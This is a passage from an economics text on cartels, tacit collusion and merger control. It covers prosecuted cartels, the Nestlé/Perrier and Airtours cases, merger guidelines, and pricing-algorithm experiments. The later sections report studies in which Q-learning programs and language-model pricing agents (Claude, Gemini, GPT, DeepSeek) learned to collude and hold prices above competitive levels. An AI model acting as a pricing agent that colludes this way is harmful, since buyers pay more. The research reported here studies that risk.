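This estimate is weak evidence that numbers don't matter, because it covers only cartels that formed. Twenty firms probably attempt a cartel only where conditions are unusually good, so large cartels may last as long as small ones even if adding a member would weaken any given cartel. The estimate also controls for whether a trade association took part, and associations significantly reduced natural breakups. If large cartels survive because they set up associations, the estimate leaves out the difficulty that the associations solved.

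A cartel's market share has a clearer effect. Dick, Marquez and Suslow each found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market, which fits the argument that outsiders weaken a cartel.

### What breaks cartels up

Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels, in some cases after a member had confessed in return for leniency. About a sixth broke up before the authorities intervened, because of cheating or competition from outsiders. Cheating was the main cause in only six cases, and those cartels still lasted 7.7 years on average. In many others, members cheated a little for years and the cartel survived. The 2006 survey likewise concludes that cartels fail most often because new firms enter or members cannot agree on new terms.

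A third of the cartels had rules for compensating members that sold less than their quota, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up naturally. The 19% that punished a member were significantly more likely to break up naturally. This is consistent with the theory of retaliation, since firms punish only when the threat of punishment has failed to deter cheating. In several cases the punishment followed a dispute over the terms, so the dispute may have caused both the punishment and the breakup.

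Differences in patience also mattered. A cartel was significantly more likely to break up naturally if one member's income did not cover its interest payments, but the market interest rate had no significant effect. In theory, a cartel can keep an impatient member by giving it a larger share of sales. The result suggests that cartels often fail to do this when a member is close to bankruptcy, which may be because the firm needs cash sooner than a larger quota can provide it.

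### Vitamins and heating pipes

The vitamins conspiracy of the 1990s consisted of separate agreements for individual vitamins. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF took part in several, and in two they were the only members. Under the vitamin A agreement, a producer that sold ahead of its quota had to slow its sales so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from them. A firm that oversold by ten tons and then bought ten tons from its rivals at the cartel price gave them the profit on those tons, so it had little reason to oversell.

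The lysine cartel used the same kind of rule, although Ajinomoto's quota was about twelve times Cheil's. Compensation in proportion to overselling works for members of any size, whereas the effectiveness of threatening a price war depends on a member's size.

Roche, the leading producer of vitamin B2, also used public data to check on its partners. Takeda was the only member that made B2 in Japan, so Roche could see from Japanese export statistics how much Takeda was selling abroad. Quotas and checks did not protect the members from firms outside the agreements. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. According to Roche, the members decided in the first half of 1994 to end the B6 agreement.

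In the pre-insulated heating pipe cartel, a large firm disciplined a smaller one. Members exchanged auditors' certificates of their total pipe sales each year. When the producer Løgstør refused terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, ABB reacted angrily and prices in major markets fell by 20%. The cartel survived the price war, though for a time its members met only in twos and threes. Powerpipe, an outsider that the cartel had tried to drive out of business, later complained to the European Commission, and the resulting investigation ended the cartel.

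### Collusion that leaves no case file

These samples cover only firms that formed a cartel and were caught, so they could hide a strong effect of the number of firms on collusion. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 two-firm industries collude tacitly and 5 form cartels, while none of 100 six-firm industries colludes tacitly and 15 form cartels. Collusion is then almost four times as common with two firms, but if both kinds of cartel were caught equally often, the samples would contain three times as many six-firm cartels as two-firm cartels.

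Detection may distort the numbers further. Posner suggested that cartels with few members are harder to find. Evidence from the 81 international cartels partly supports this, because authorities were more likely to break up those that relied on trade associations, which tend to have more members. The number of members itself had no significant effect on the likelihood of being broken up, but authorities eventually caught all 81, so the sample excludes cartels that nobody found. The files also omit many cartels that collapsed within months, which makes the average cartel look more durable than it is.

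Legal cartels had no reason to hide, so studying them avoids the problem of detection. Symeonidis (2003) compared 71 British industries that had registered price agreements with 80 that had not. Collusion became more common as concentration rose, up to a point, and then less common. He suggests that very concentrated industries tend to have unequal firms, which find it harder to collude. Industries with only a handful of firms may also not have needed a written agreement. Finally, cartels keep more firms in business, as the previous section explained, so they may have reduced concentration themselves.

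### How unequal cartel members are

Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, measured the sizes of cartel members as well as their number. Their sample is 41 cartels that the European Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The median cartel had five members and the mean was six. About a quarter had only two or three members, but this share is approximate because their counts of cartels by number of members add up to 45, not 41. They left out cases involving associations of firms, which probably removed some of the largest cartels.

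They then compared the two largest members of each cartel with the markets in which the Commission had expected a merger to lead to tacit collusion. Those markets almost always had two roughly equal firms, as *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2011) shows. Only five of the 41 cartels fitted that description. In another 11, one member was so much larger than the rest that the Commission would have worried about single-firm dominance. The other 25 would have raised neither concern. In most of these, the largest member had less than 40% of the cartel's sales and the second largest less than 30%.

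Davies and Olczak measured each member's share of the cartel's sales, not of the whole market, which makes the members look larger than they were. This matters only in some cases, because the median cartel covered about 90% of its market. A more important weakness is that they did not compare cartels with ordinary industries. If the largest firm in most industries is two or three times the size of the next, cartels could have unequal members and still be more common where firms are similar. The sample therefore shows that unequal firms can form cartels, but not that inequality makes cartels more likely.

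### What a cartel adds to tacit collusion

Garrod and Olczak offer an explanation for why cartels form where tacit collusion works badly. Firms in their model can share sales figures to avoid accidental price wars, but then they risk a fine. The gain from a cartel is therefore the profit that firms would have lost to those wars under tacit collusion.

The table shows how much a cartel would raise the average price above its level under tacit collusion in the four markets from the section on capacities. Each market has between 300 and 340 buyers, a maximum price of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9. All four can sustain tacit collusion at this discount factor, and a cartel would hold the price at 100 in each.

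| Capacities | Price increase from forming a cartel |
|---|---|
| 134-134-134 | 7 |
| 160-134-108 | 19 |
| 201-201 | 0 |
| 268-134 | 7 |

If the risk of a fine costs the firms as much as a price cut of 10, only the three unequal firms form a cartel, because the two equal firms would gain nothing from one. A fine proportional to revenue would cost all four cartels about the same, so it would mainly deter those that add least to the price. Garrod and Olczak criticise American and European fines for this reason.

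They cite legal cartels as evidence that poor detection cannot fully explain why so many cartels have numerous or unequal members. But legal cartels also pose a problem for their own explanation. Firms that face no fine, even in concentrated industries, should be willing to exchange sales figures whenever this would prevent even an occasional price war. Yet Dick found that American firms were less likely to form legal export cartels in concentrated industries. The model can explain this only if tacit collusion in those industries was nearly perfect or a cartel was costly to organise.

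The model also leaves out bargaining. As the section on costs showed, unequal firms need to negotiate how much each will sell, which they can do only by talking. This gives them another reason to form a cartel, and is consistent with the detailed quotas in the lysine and vitamins cases.

### Cartels compared with the laboratory

Prosecuted cartels usually have four to eight members, which fits the experimental finding that groups of this size usually have to talk in order to collude.

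In the case files, large cartels last about as long as small ones, but in Fonseca and Normann's experimental Bertrand markets, agreements among six or eight firms broke down sooner than agreements among four. The experimenters assigned participants to groups of a fixed size, whereas real firms choose whether to attempt a cartel and can hire auditors or compensate one another. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how group size affects stability when nothing else changes.

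Nearly a fifth of the cartels in Davies and Olczak's sample had only two members. The experiments may also explain why two firms would risk an illegal agreement instead of colluding tacitly. In the experiment by Huck and colleagues, four of the six duopolies failed to collude without talking.

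## Merger control and the use of symmetry as a warning sign

Engel describes merger control as a precaution, because authorities can rarely detect tacit collusion and have trouble stopping it when they do. They therefore try to predict it when two firms ask to merge. A merger removes a firm, which should make collusion easier, but it often leaves the remaining firms less equal, which should make collusion harder.

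### Two kinds of harm

A merger has unilateral effects if the merged firm gains by raising its price while its rivals go on competing. It has coordinated effects if it makes the remaining firms more likely to collude, or lets them collude more successfully. The model from the section on capacities shows how much these effects can differ. Suppose there are 300 buyers who will each pay up to 100, and three firms that can each serve 134 of them. If two of the firms merge, the authority might approve the merger on the condition, called a remedy, that the merged firm sells 67 units of capacity to its rival, which leaves two equal firms.

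| Market | Capacities | HHI | Average price if the firms compete | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 134-134-134 | 3,333 | 32 | 0.33 |
| After the merger | 268-134 | 5,556 | 83 | 0.67 |
| After the merger and the remedy | 201-201 | 5,000 | 66 | 0.50 |

Before the merger each firm has a third of the market, so the HHI is 3 × 33.3², or 3,333. After the merger the shares are 66.7% and 33.3%, so the HHI is 4,444 + 1,111. The increase of 2,222 is twice the product of the merging firms' shares, a shortcut that works for any merger.

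If firms collude whenever they can, whether the remedy helps buyers depends on the firms' patience. With a discount factor of 0.3, they compete in all three markets, and the remedy lowers the price from 83 to 66. At 0.6, the three original firms collude and charge 100, the merger ends their collusion, and the remedy restores it. Above 0.67, firms can collude in every case, so neither the merger nor the remedy changes the price. The remedy lowers the HHI, so an authority that looks only at concentration would always expect it to help.

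Many economists consider coordinated effects the more harmful of the two, because colluding firms might share the monopoly profit forever. On that view, a merger that breaks up collusion by creating one powerful firm can benefit buyers. *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints* (Garrod and Olczak, 2014) shows that this benefit depends on firms seeing one another's prices. If they cannot see them, accidental price wars can push the average collusive price below what two unequal firms would charge without colluding, as in the earlier example with 300 to 350 buyers.

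### Mergers that even out an industry

Many mergers make the remaining firms more equal, and in theory these are the mergers most likely to make collusion easier. Dargaud (2008), in *Mergers, cartels and leniency programs*, modeled firms that choose how much to produce and whose costs are lower the more of the industry's capital they own. She found that a merger between two of several equal firms makes collusion harder, because the firms outside the merger become relatively small and have more reason to deviate. A merger makes collusion easier only if the merging firms were sufficiently smaller than the rest.

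The table shows one industry through two mergers, the first between its two smallest firms and the second between two of the four equal firms that remain. The thresholds come from Dargaud's profit formulas and do not account for the risk that an authority detects the collusion.

| Shares of capital (%) | HHI | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 25-25-25-12.5-12.5 | 2,188 | 0.65 |
| 25-25-25-25 | 2,500 | 0.53 |
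| 50-25-25 | 3,750 | 0.75 |

The first merger raises the HHI by only 312 and makes collusion much easier. The second raises it by 1,250 and makes collusion harder than it was at the start. Its unilateral effects could still be serious, because one firm now owns half the capital.

The merger of the American brewers Miller and Coors is a real example of the first kind. Both were smaller than Anheuser-Busch, the market leader, and combining them created a firm closer to it in size. As the section on mavericks explained, Coors had limited how high the firms could set their prices, and the merger removed that limit.

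### Nestlé, Perrier and the Volvic spring

In February 1992, Nestlé notified the European Commission of a bid for Perrier. Both companies sold bottled water in France, where the only other large producer was BSN. Nestlé and Perrier had agreed that if the bid succeeded, BSN would get Volvic, one of Perrier's main sources of still water. Nestlé and BSN would then each have had 38% of the market, so neither would have looked dominant.

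The Commission could then block a merger only if it created or strengthened a dominant position. Here it argued that two firms could hold a dominant position together. It noted that the two survivors would be similar in size, neither would have a significant cost advantage, and the technology was mature. Producers could also monitor one another, buyers did not respond much to price, and entry was difficult. The Commission objected to the merger with or without the Volvic transfer, but approved it in July after Nestlé promised to sell several brands and three billion litres of annual capacity to a new competitor.

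Compte and colleagues applied their model to the possible outcomes. They had to estimate capacities because the published decision left out individual firms' figures. Perrier could supply more than twice the whole market, while Nestlé and BSN could each supply about a third of it. The thresholds in the table are theirs. The HHI counts only the large producers, and the price column follows from their model.

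| Outcome | HHI | Price if the firms compete (% of maximum) | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 2,110 | 54 | 0.59 |
| Merger without the Volvic transfer | 3,340 | 88 | 0.75 |
| Merger with the Volvic transfer | 2,890 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Merger as approved, with a new competitor | – | 0 | 0.61 |

The Volvic transfer would have made collusion easier than any other outcome would have. Without Volvic, BSN could have served only a third of buyers, too few to threaten the merged firm with a serious price war. With it, each firm could have served the whole market and so punished the other. Compte and colleagues suggest that the firms' stated aim of avoiding a dominant position may have been consistent with an undisclosed wish to collude.

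They conclude that the merger without the transfer would have been better for competition than the one the Commission approved. The price column is a strong reason to doubt this. If BSN can supply only 34% of buyers, the merged firm can charge the other 66% the maximum price without any cooperation from BSN, and the average price is 88% of the maximum. Preventing collusion by blocking the transfer therefore saves buyers at most 12%. If the firms would not have colluded even with the transfer, the transfer is far better for buyers, because two firms that can each serve everyone compete the price down to cost. Real brands have loyal customers, so the price would not have fallen that far, but buyers should still have been better off with the transfer in that case.

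All four thresholds are also low. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the merger without the transfer prevents collusion only if prices stay fixed for more than about three years, and the merger with the transfer only if they stay fixed for more than about seven. Compte and colleagues say they care about the ranking of the thresholds, not their levels, because other obstacles to collusion could raise all of them.

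The approved remedy avoided part of the problem by giving capacity to a new competitor instead of an existing one. In the model, it makes collusion harder than the Volvic transfer does and keeps the competitive price just as low. The remedy left collusion about as easy as it was before the merger.

### Airtours and its conditions

In a 1998 case about the German potash producer Kali und Salz, the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission could act against collective dominance. The following year the Commission blocked a bid by the British tour operator Airtours for its rival First Choice. In the market for short-haul package holidays, Thomson had 27%, Airtours 21%, Thomas Cook 20% and First Choice 11%. The merger would have left three large firms with 32%, 27% and 20%, and raised the HHI for the large operators from 1,691 to 2,153. The Commission feared that the three firms would tacitly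 limit the number of holidays they put on sale.

The Court of First Instance overturned the decision in 2002. As Engel reports, it set three conditions for a finding of collective dominance:

- Each firm must be able to see whether the others are following the common policy.
- The coordination must be sustainable over time, which requires a credible threat of retaliation.
- Current and future competitors, and customers, must not be able to undo the results.

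These three conditions correspond closely to the theory in the earlier sections. Transparency corresponds to Stigler's detection problem and retaliation to the punishment in the repeated game, while the third condition covers fringe firms, entrants and large buyers. The court found that the Commission had not proved any of the three. Tour operators planned capacity through many separate decisions about hotels, flights and dates, which rivals could not easily follow. They also fixed most of their capacity long before the season, so a firm that had put too many holidays on sale could expect little effective retaliation until the next year.

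The finding on transparency is the more persuasive of the two. In the simplest theory, three equal firms at ordinary interest rates can collude even if retaliation takes several years, so a one-season delay would not stop them. But if firms cannot tell a rival's expansion from weak demand, patience does not solve the problem.

The next major test was the 2004 merger of the music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann (BMG), which reduced the number of large record companies from five to four. The Commission first objected, then approved the merger, partly because discounts on individual albums made prices too hard to follow. Impala, an association of independent labels, challenged the approval and won in 2006, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2008. It accepted the Airtours conditions but said the Commission should consider how the suspected coordination would work as a whole,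 rather than check each condition in isolation. An album discount, for example, matters only if the firms would collude on the discounted price and have no other way of learning it.

The Court of Justice held that the Commission must approve or block a merger according to its most likely economic outcome. An authority therefore cannot block a merger merely because the remaining firms would be similar enough to collude.

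### How few and how equal

Davies, Olczak and Coles (2011) tried to infer from the Commission's decisions which market structures it considered prone to tacit collusion. They compared the firms' market shares in 62 mergers where the Commission might have found coordinated effects. The Commission almost never expected tacit collusion among more than two firms, and it required the two to have very similar shares. Its unsuccessful case in Airtours, which involved three firms, was therefore unusual.

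This is evidence of what the Commission believed, not of where firms actually collude tacitly. The sample may also include cases where the Commission was really worried about unilateral effects, because until 2004 collective dominance was its main way to stop a merger that would leave no single dominant firm. The 2004 Merger Regulation removed the incentive to use the concept this way by covering any merger that would significantly impede effective competition.

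The pattern fits the laboratory evidence that tacit collusion is more common between two firms than in larger groups, but it fits the record of prosecuted cartels much less well, because those cartels seldom had two roughly equal leading members.

### The American and European guidelines

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued new Merger Guidelines in December 2023. They presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. They also treat a market as susceptible to coordination if it meets any one of three primary conditions:

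- The merger significantly increases concentration in a market that is highly concentrated afterwards.
- Firms in the market have coordinated before, or tried to.
- The merger eliminates a maverick or significantly changes its incentives.

The agencies treat differences between firms as a secondary factor, under the heading of aligned incentives. They explain that a firm with a small market share may gain more from winning new customers than from coordinating, so a merger that removes it can raise the risk of coordination. They also look at how easily firms can observe one another and how quickly they can respond.

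In the example with three equal firms, the merger raises the HHI by 2,222 points, to 5,556, so the agencies would presume a risk of coordination even though the critical discount factor doubles. The merging firms could argue that the survivors would be too unequal to collude, but this would not help them much, because the same inequality lets the merged firm raise prices on its own.

According to Engel, the European guidelines of 2004 adopted the Airtours conditions almost word for word, and there was little substantive difference between American and European law when he wrote. The Commission stated in the guidelines that firms may find it easier to agree on terms if they are relatively symmetric, especially in costs, market shares, capacity and vertical integration (owning their suppliers or distributors).

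The Commission is now replacing these guidelines. It published a draft on 30 April 2026 and plans to finish the review in the last quarter of the year (European Commission, 2026). The draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (European Commission, 2026) keeps the structure of the Airtours test, with separate headings for reaching terms, monitoring and deterrence, and disruption. Market shares and the HHI remain indicators, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the draft avoids rigid thresholds below which a merger is safe.

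The Commission now recognises that firms can coordinate in asymmetric markets, which is its largest change on symmetry. It adds two ways they might do so. Firms might follow a price leader, as the American brewers appear to have done, or they might meet in several markets and use one to support collusion in another. Both may help unequal firms, since a leader solves the problem of choosing a price and meeting in several markets gives firms more ways to divide the gains.

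The draft also clarifies that a return to normal competition is usually a sufficient deterrent, so the Commission would rarely need to identify a special punishment. In the theory, this standard is right when every firm would lose a lot in a price war, but it is weak for a firm with 268 of 402 units of capacity, which would lose little.

Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli* (2026) reports that the General Court held on 9 September 2026 that the Commission's guidelines provide a general framework but do not limit its discretion. The case concerned a dominant travel platform, not collusion, but the Commission could presumably rely on the same reasoning if it feared coordination in a market that its guidelines do not describe.

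### Does symmetry work as a screen?

Much of the theory supports the use of symmetry as a warning sign. But when three or more firms have far more capacity than they need, some inequality can make collusion easier, so a screen based on symmetry could give the wrong result. An authority would need capacity figures to notice this, because it cannot tell from market shares.

Fonseca and Normann's laboratory markets, described in the section on capacities, can be used to test the screen. Two different mergers produce a market with capacities of 268 and 134. One joins two of three equal firms, and the other joins the largest and smallest of three firms with capacities of 160, 134 and 108. The table compares the average prices in these markets, which different groups of participants played.

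| Merger | Price before | Price after | Change in critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134-134-134 to 268-134 | 65 | 73 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 160-134-108 to 268-134 | 44 | 73 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 134-134-134 to 201-201, with an equalising remedy | 65 | 78 | 0.33 to 0.50 |

Prices were higher after the merger in every row, although the critical discount factor implies that collusion became harder each time. The increase in the first row was not statistically significant. In the second row, the firms were already unequal before the merger, and the price was about 30 higher after it. Losing a firm therefore outweighed the added inequality in these markets, at least on average.

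The equalising remedy did not help buyers. The two equal firms charged about 5 more than the two unequal ones, even though they should have charged 17 less if the firms were competing. The observed difference was significant only at the 10% level. This is the best experimental support for Compte and colleagues' warning about such remedies, but the equal firms' prices also fit a cycle of undercutting without collusion, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

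An authority can reasonably use symmetry to decide which mergers to examine for coordinated effects, but it should not treat inequality between the remaining firms as a reason to approve one. Buyers paid more after both laboratory mergers that created an unequal pair of firms. Symmetry also gives many false alarms, since most of the identical duopolies in the experiment by Huck and colleagues failed to collude. An authority that finds two equal firms still has to show how they would reach an understanding.

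## Pricing algorithms as competitors

Firms increasingly use software to set their prices, and economists have tested such programs in the same repeated games that human subjects play in the laboratory. Some of the programs start with no information about the market and learn by trial and error. Others are language models, the systems behind chatbots, which set each price based on written instructions and past prices.

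Collusion between pricing programs differs from an agreement among AI companies to slow down, which would be a decision by the people who run the labs. The company that built a petrol station's pricing program may not even know that a rival station uses one too. The experiments are useful here because they test whether the number of firms and the differences between them still matter when the players are not people.

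### The standard market and the collusion index

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses the market that most later experiments copy. Each firm sells its own version of a product that costs 1 to make, and all firms set prices at the same time in every period. A firm that charges p has weight w = e^(4(2 − p)). Its share of all potential buyers is its weight divided by 1 plus the sum of all firms' weights, where the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Economists call this logit demand. Because the products differ, a firm that undercuts its rivals wins some but not all of their customers, and prices stay above cost even under competition.

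The table gives the benchmarks that follow from this formula. The critical discount factor is for holding the monopoly price with a grim trigger.

| Firms | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 |

Experimenters usually set the discount factor at 0.95, so in theory all four markets can collude.

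The collusion index is (π − πN)/(πM − πN), where π is the firms' average profit, πN the competitive profit and πM the monopoly profit. It is 0 if the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. With four firms, the competitive profit is 0.08 per firm and the monopoly profit is 0.20, so an average profit of 0.14 gives an index of about one half. The index can be negative, either because prices are below the competitive level or because they are so high that most buyers leave.

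### Learning by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge in every situation, meaning the prices the firms charged in the last period. After each period, the program updates the value of the price it just charged. The new value is 85% of the old one plus 15% of a fresh estimate, which is the profit just earned plus 0.95 times the best value in the new situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often over time.

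These programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. A price cut led to a limited period of punishment, after which the programs gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened as the number of firms increased but was still substantial with three and four. Part of the decline may come from the greater difficulty of learning rather than a stronger temptation to undercut. With 15 possible prices, each program has 3,375 values to learn in a duopoly and about 760,000 in a market with four firms.

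The algorithms also colluded when firms had unequal costs, and the high-cost firm gained more relative to its competitive profit than the low-cost firm did. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* tested unequal costs in a Cournot duopoly where the price is 91 minus total output. In one market both firms have a unit cost of 19. In six others the gap between their costs widens, up to 1 for one firm and 37 for the other. Without collusion, total output would be 48 in all seven markets. Over 1,000 simulations of each market, the algorithms' total output averaged around 40, whereas people in similar markets who could not talk to each other did not collude.

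The paper concludes that unequal markets are relatively more collusive, but the profit-based collusion index falls from 0.85 with equal costs to 0 in the most unequal market. With equal costs, the two programs together earned about 1,275, between the competitive profit of 1,152 and the monopoly profit of 1,296. In the most unequal market they earned about 1,800, the same as under competition. The paper instead compares output with the monopoly level, which rises from 36 to 45 as the low-cost firm becomes more efficient. The programs' output rose more slowly, so it went from above the monopoly level to below it. Buyers still got slightly more output in the unequal markets.

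The programs split the profit roughly by equal relative gains, a rule under which each firm earns the same multiple of what it could earn if its rival flooded the market. In the most unequal market, this rule would give the high-cost firm about 70, compared with 36 under competition, and the low-cost firm about 1,750, slightly less than the 1,764 it would earn under competition. The low-cost firm would therefore gain nothing from colluding, which is the same obstacle that unequal costs create in theory.

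Differences between the programs themselves may work differently. Siegieda (2026) reports that giving two Q-learning firms unequal memories made collusion more stable.

### Two to five language models

Language models can play a pricing game without any training in the market. In the usual design, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) follows, each model sees the last 100 periods and the plans it wrote in the previous period. The game lasts 300 periods, and the researchers measure prices mainly over the last 50.

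Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number of firms and did ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each number. Every firm used the same DeepSeek model, with instructions to maximise profit at a discount factor of 0.95.

| Firms | Average price | Reported rise over 1.47 | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.00 |
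| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 0.36 |

The third column compares every market with the competitive price for two firms, which understates collusion in markets with more firms. The index uses each market's own benchmarks and is calculated as if all firms charged the average price. The five-firm index of 0.36 is probably too low, because prices never settled with five firms and the paper reports the lowest price in the final period. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the classical prediction about the number of firms holds for language models, but in these figures it holds only from three firms upwards, and four firms still kept more than half of the possible gain.

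The choice of model can matter more than the number of firms. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-firm markets with the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Each type of market had 20 runs of 200 periods. When one model ran all four firms, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT firms had a negative index but were not competing, since their average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price.

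Four firms are therefore not always too many for algorithms to collude. In the human Bertrand markets without chat described earlier, four firms earned only 6% of the monopoly profit. Their products were identical, though, which makes undercutting more tempting. Tai simulated Q-learning firms bidding for defence contracts and found that adding bidders can still markedly reduce the profit they extract from the buyer.

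### When the firms run different models

Lee also tested markets with mixed models, in which two models ran two firms each or each of the four models ran one firm. For each model, the last column of the table gives the average index across the markets in which that model ran every firm.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average of their own markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
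| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixed markets were less collusive than the others overall (0.31 against 0.40), but the difference was not significant. The drop was clearest in the market with all four models. Mixtures with Gemini scored higher than the average of their component models, but none of the differences between pairs is significant by Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons.

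Lee explains the pattern by each model's starting price and when it stops adjusting. Every Gemini firm started at a price of 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods, and then these two models rarely changed them, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. GPT firms never stopped adjusting, and only 11 of the 100 markets that included them settled, compared with 102 of the 120 markets without them.

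The firms that kept prices high did not earn the most. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini firms charged more on average (1.85 against 1.79) but earned less (an index of 0.59 against 0.87). When the models were paired, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. With all four models in one market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Lee compares this to the theory of price leadership, in which a cartel holds up the price while outsiders sell as much as they want.

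Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found a similar division with the older GPT-4. The model ran all five firms, whose market shares ranged from 35% down to 5%, and in three runs the price averaged 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four larger firms restricted output, while the smallest produced more than its competitive amount and earned over twice its competitive profit. When the two largest firms always chose the most profitable response to their rivals' last outputs, the price fell nearly to the competitive level.

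Keppo and colleagues tested unequal pairs directly. In one experiment, they instructed one firm to care only about immediate profit. In another, one firm could not see its rival's prices. They repeated both with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. The table shows average prices, with the index (calculated as before) in brackets.

| Pair | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient firms | 1.80 (0.91) | 2.31 (0.14) |
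| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 (0.49) | 2.00 (0.96) |
| One cannot see the rival's prices | 1.58 (0.36) | 2.09 (0.83) |

They read both columns as evidence that inequality weakens collusion, and prices did fall in both. But the equal GPT-5-mini firms had priced above the monopoly level, so inequality brought them closer to it and raised their profits. Pairing a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one barely changed the price (1.78), although the firms took more than twice as long to settle. Asymmetry therefore hinders collusion between language models less reliably than theory predicts, and its effect depends on how well equal firms would have colluded.

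### Whether the programs are colluding

High prices count as collusion only if the threat of retaliation sustains them. Researchers dispute whether the high prices reached by Q-learning programs meet this test. Lee cites studies in which seemingly collusive prices arose because the programs had explored too little, or because they learned only from prices they had charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, reply that such programs learn genuinely collusive strategies if they explore at random. The tests in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* support them. Programs that could not remember past outputs, and so could not punish deviations, produced close to the competitive amount. In more than 60% of simulations with memory, neither firm could gain from a single deviation.

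The case is weaker for some language models. In Lee's settled markets, Gemini and Claude firms responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini firms, the price stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half of the competitive profit. A single firm that cut its price to 1.79 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but the price needed no threat of retaliation to last, because no firm tried undercutting it.

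Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4 restricted output deliberately. It chose nearly optimal investments while doing so, and it reached the competitive outcome against a rival that always played the equilibrium. This makes incompetence a less likely explanation, though choosing an investment was an easier problem, because spending the maximum was almost always best. Keppo and colleagues do not claim to know why the firms in their study colluded, and argue that high prices harm buyers whatever the cause.

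Results also depend on the instructions given to the algorithms. Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, gave two GPT-4 firms unit costs of 2 and 5. The firms colluded steadily when the prompt encouraged them to explore prices, but alternated between collusion and price wars when told to price aggressively. With equal costs, letting the firms talk raised the price from about 7 to nearly the cartel price of 8. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, the price of two patient firms fell from 2.31 to 1.04, well below the competitive price of 1.47. They doubt that firms would choose to add such an instruction or that authorities could check it. They report that in earlier experiments, wording changed how high prices went but not whether they exceeded the competitive level.

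Slow learning limits what the Q-learning results imply for real firms. The usual test for whether a program has finished learning requires 100,000 periods without a change in its best choices, which would take more than 11 years if prices changed every hour. Firms could train programs in simulations first, and language models avoid the problem because they settle within tens or hundreds of periods. But the markets in all these studies have fixed demand and costs and no entry. Lee also expects the ranking of models to change as companies release new ones.

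Evidence from real markets bears more directly on whether firms must be alike. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in local duopolies rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

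## The frontier AI labs and the restraint they have agreed to

By early December 2026, no group of frontier AI labs had announced a restraint agreement. Several labs had slowed down on their own, some had said they would slow down under certain conditions, and six companies had signed an accord on internal controls that does not limit how fast they develop models.

### Two labs or nine

The number of frontier labs depends on how far a company can trail the leaders and still count as one. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, counts two. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by market share, revenue growth and model capability. Other definitions include more labs.

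| Definition | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of all others, according to Sacks | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Defendants in a lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact | The two above, Google, SpaceX | 4 |
| Signed the White House accord and mainly build models, not chips | The four above, Meta | 5 |
| Up to about a year behind the leaders | The five above and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu | 9 or more |

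SpaceX is on the list because it now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models. The last row relies on an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his latest essay, he wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. No European developer, including the best known, France's Mistral, is near the top in any of these counts.

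Sacks's count looks too low. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents.

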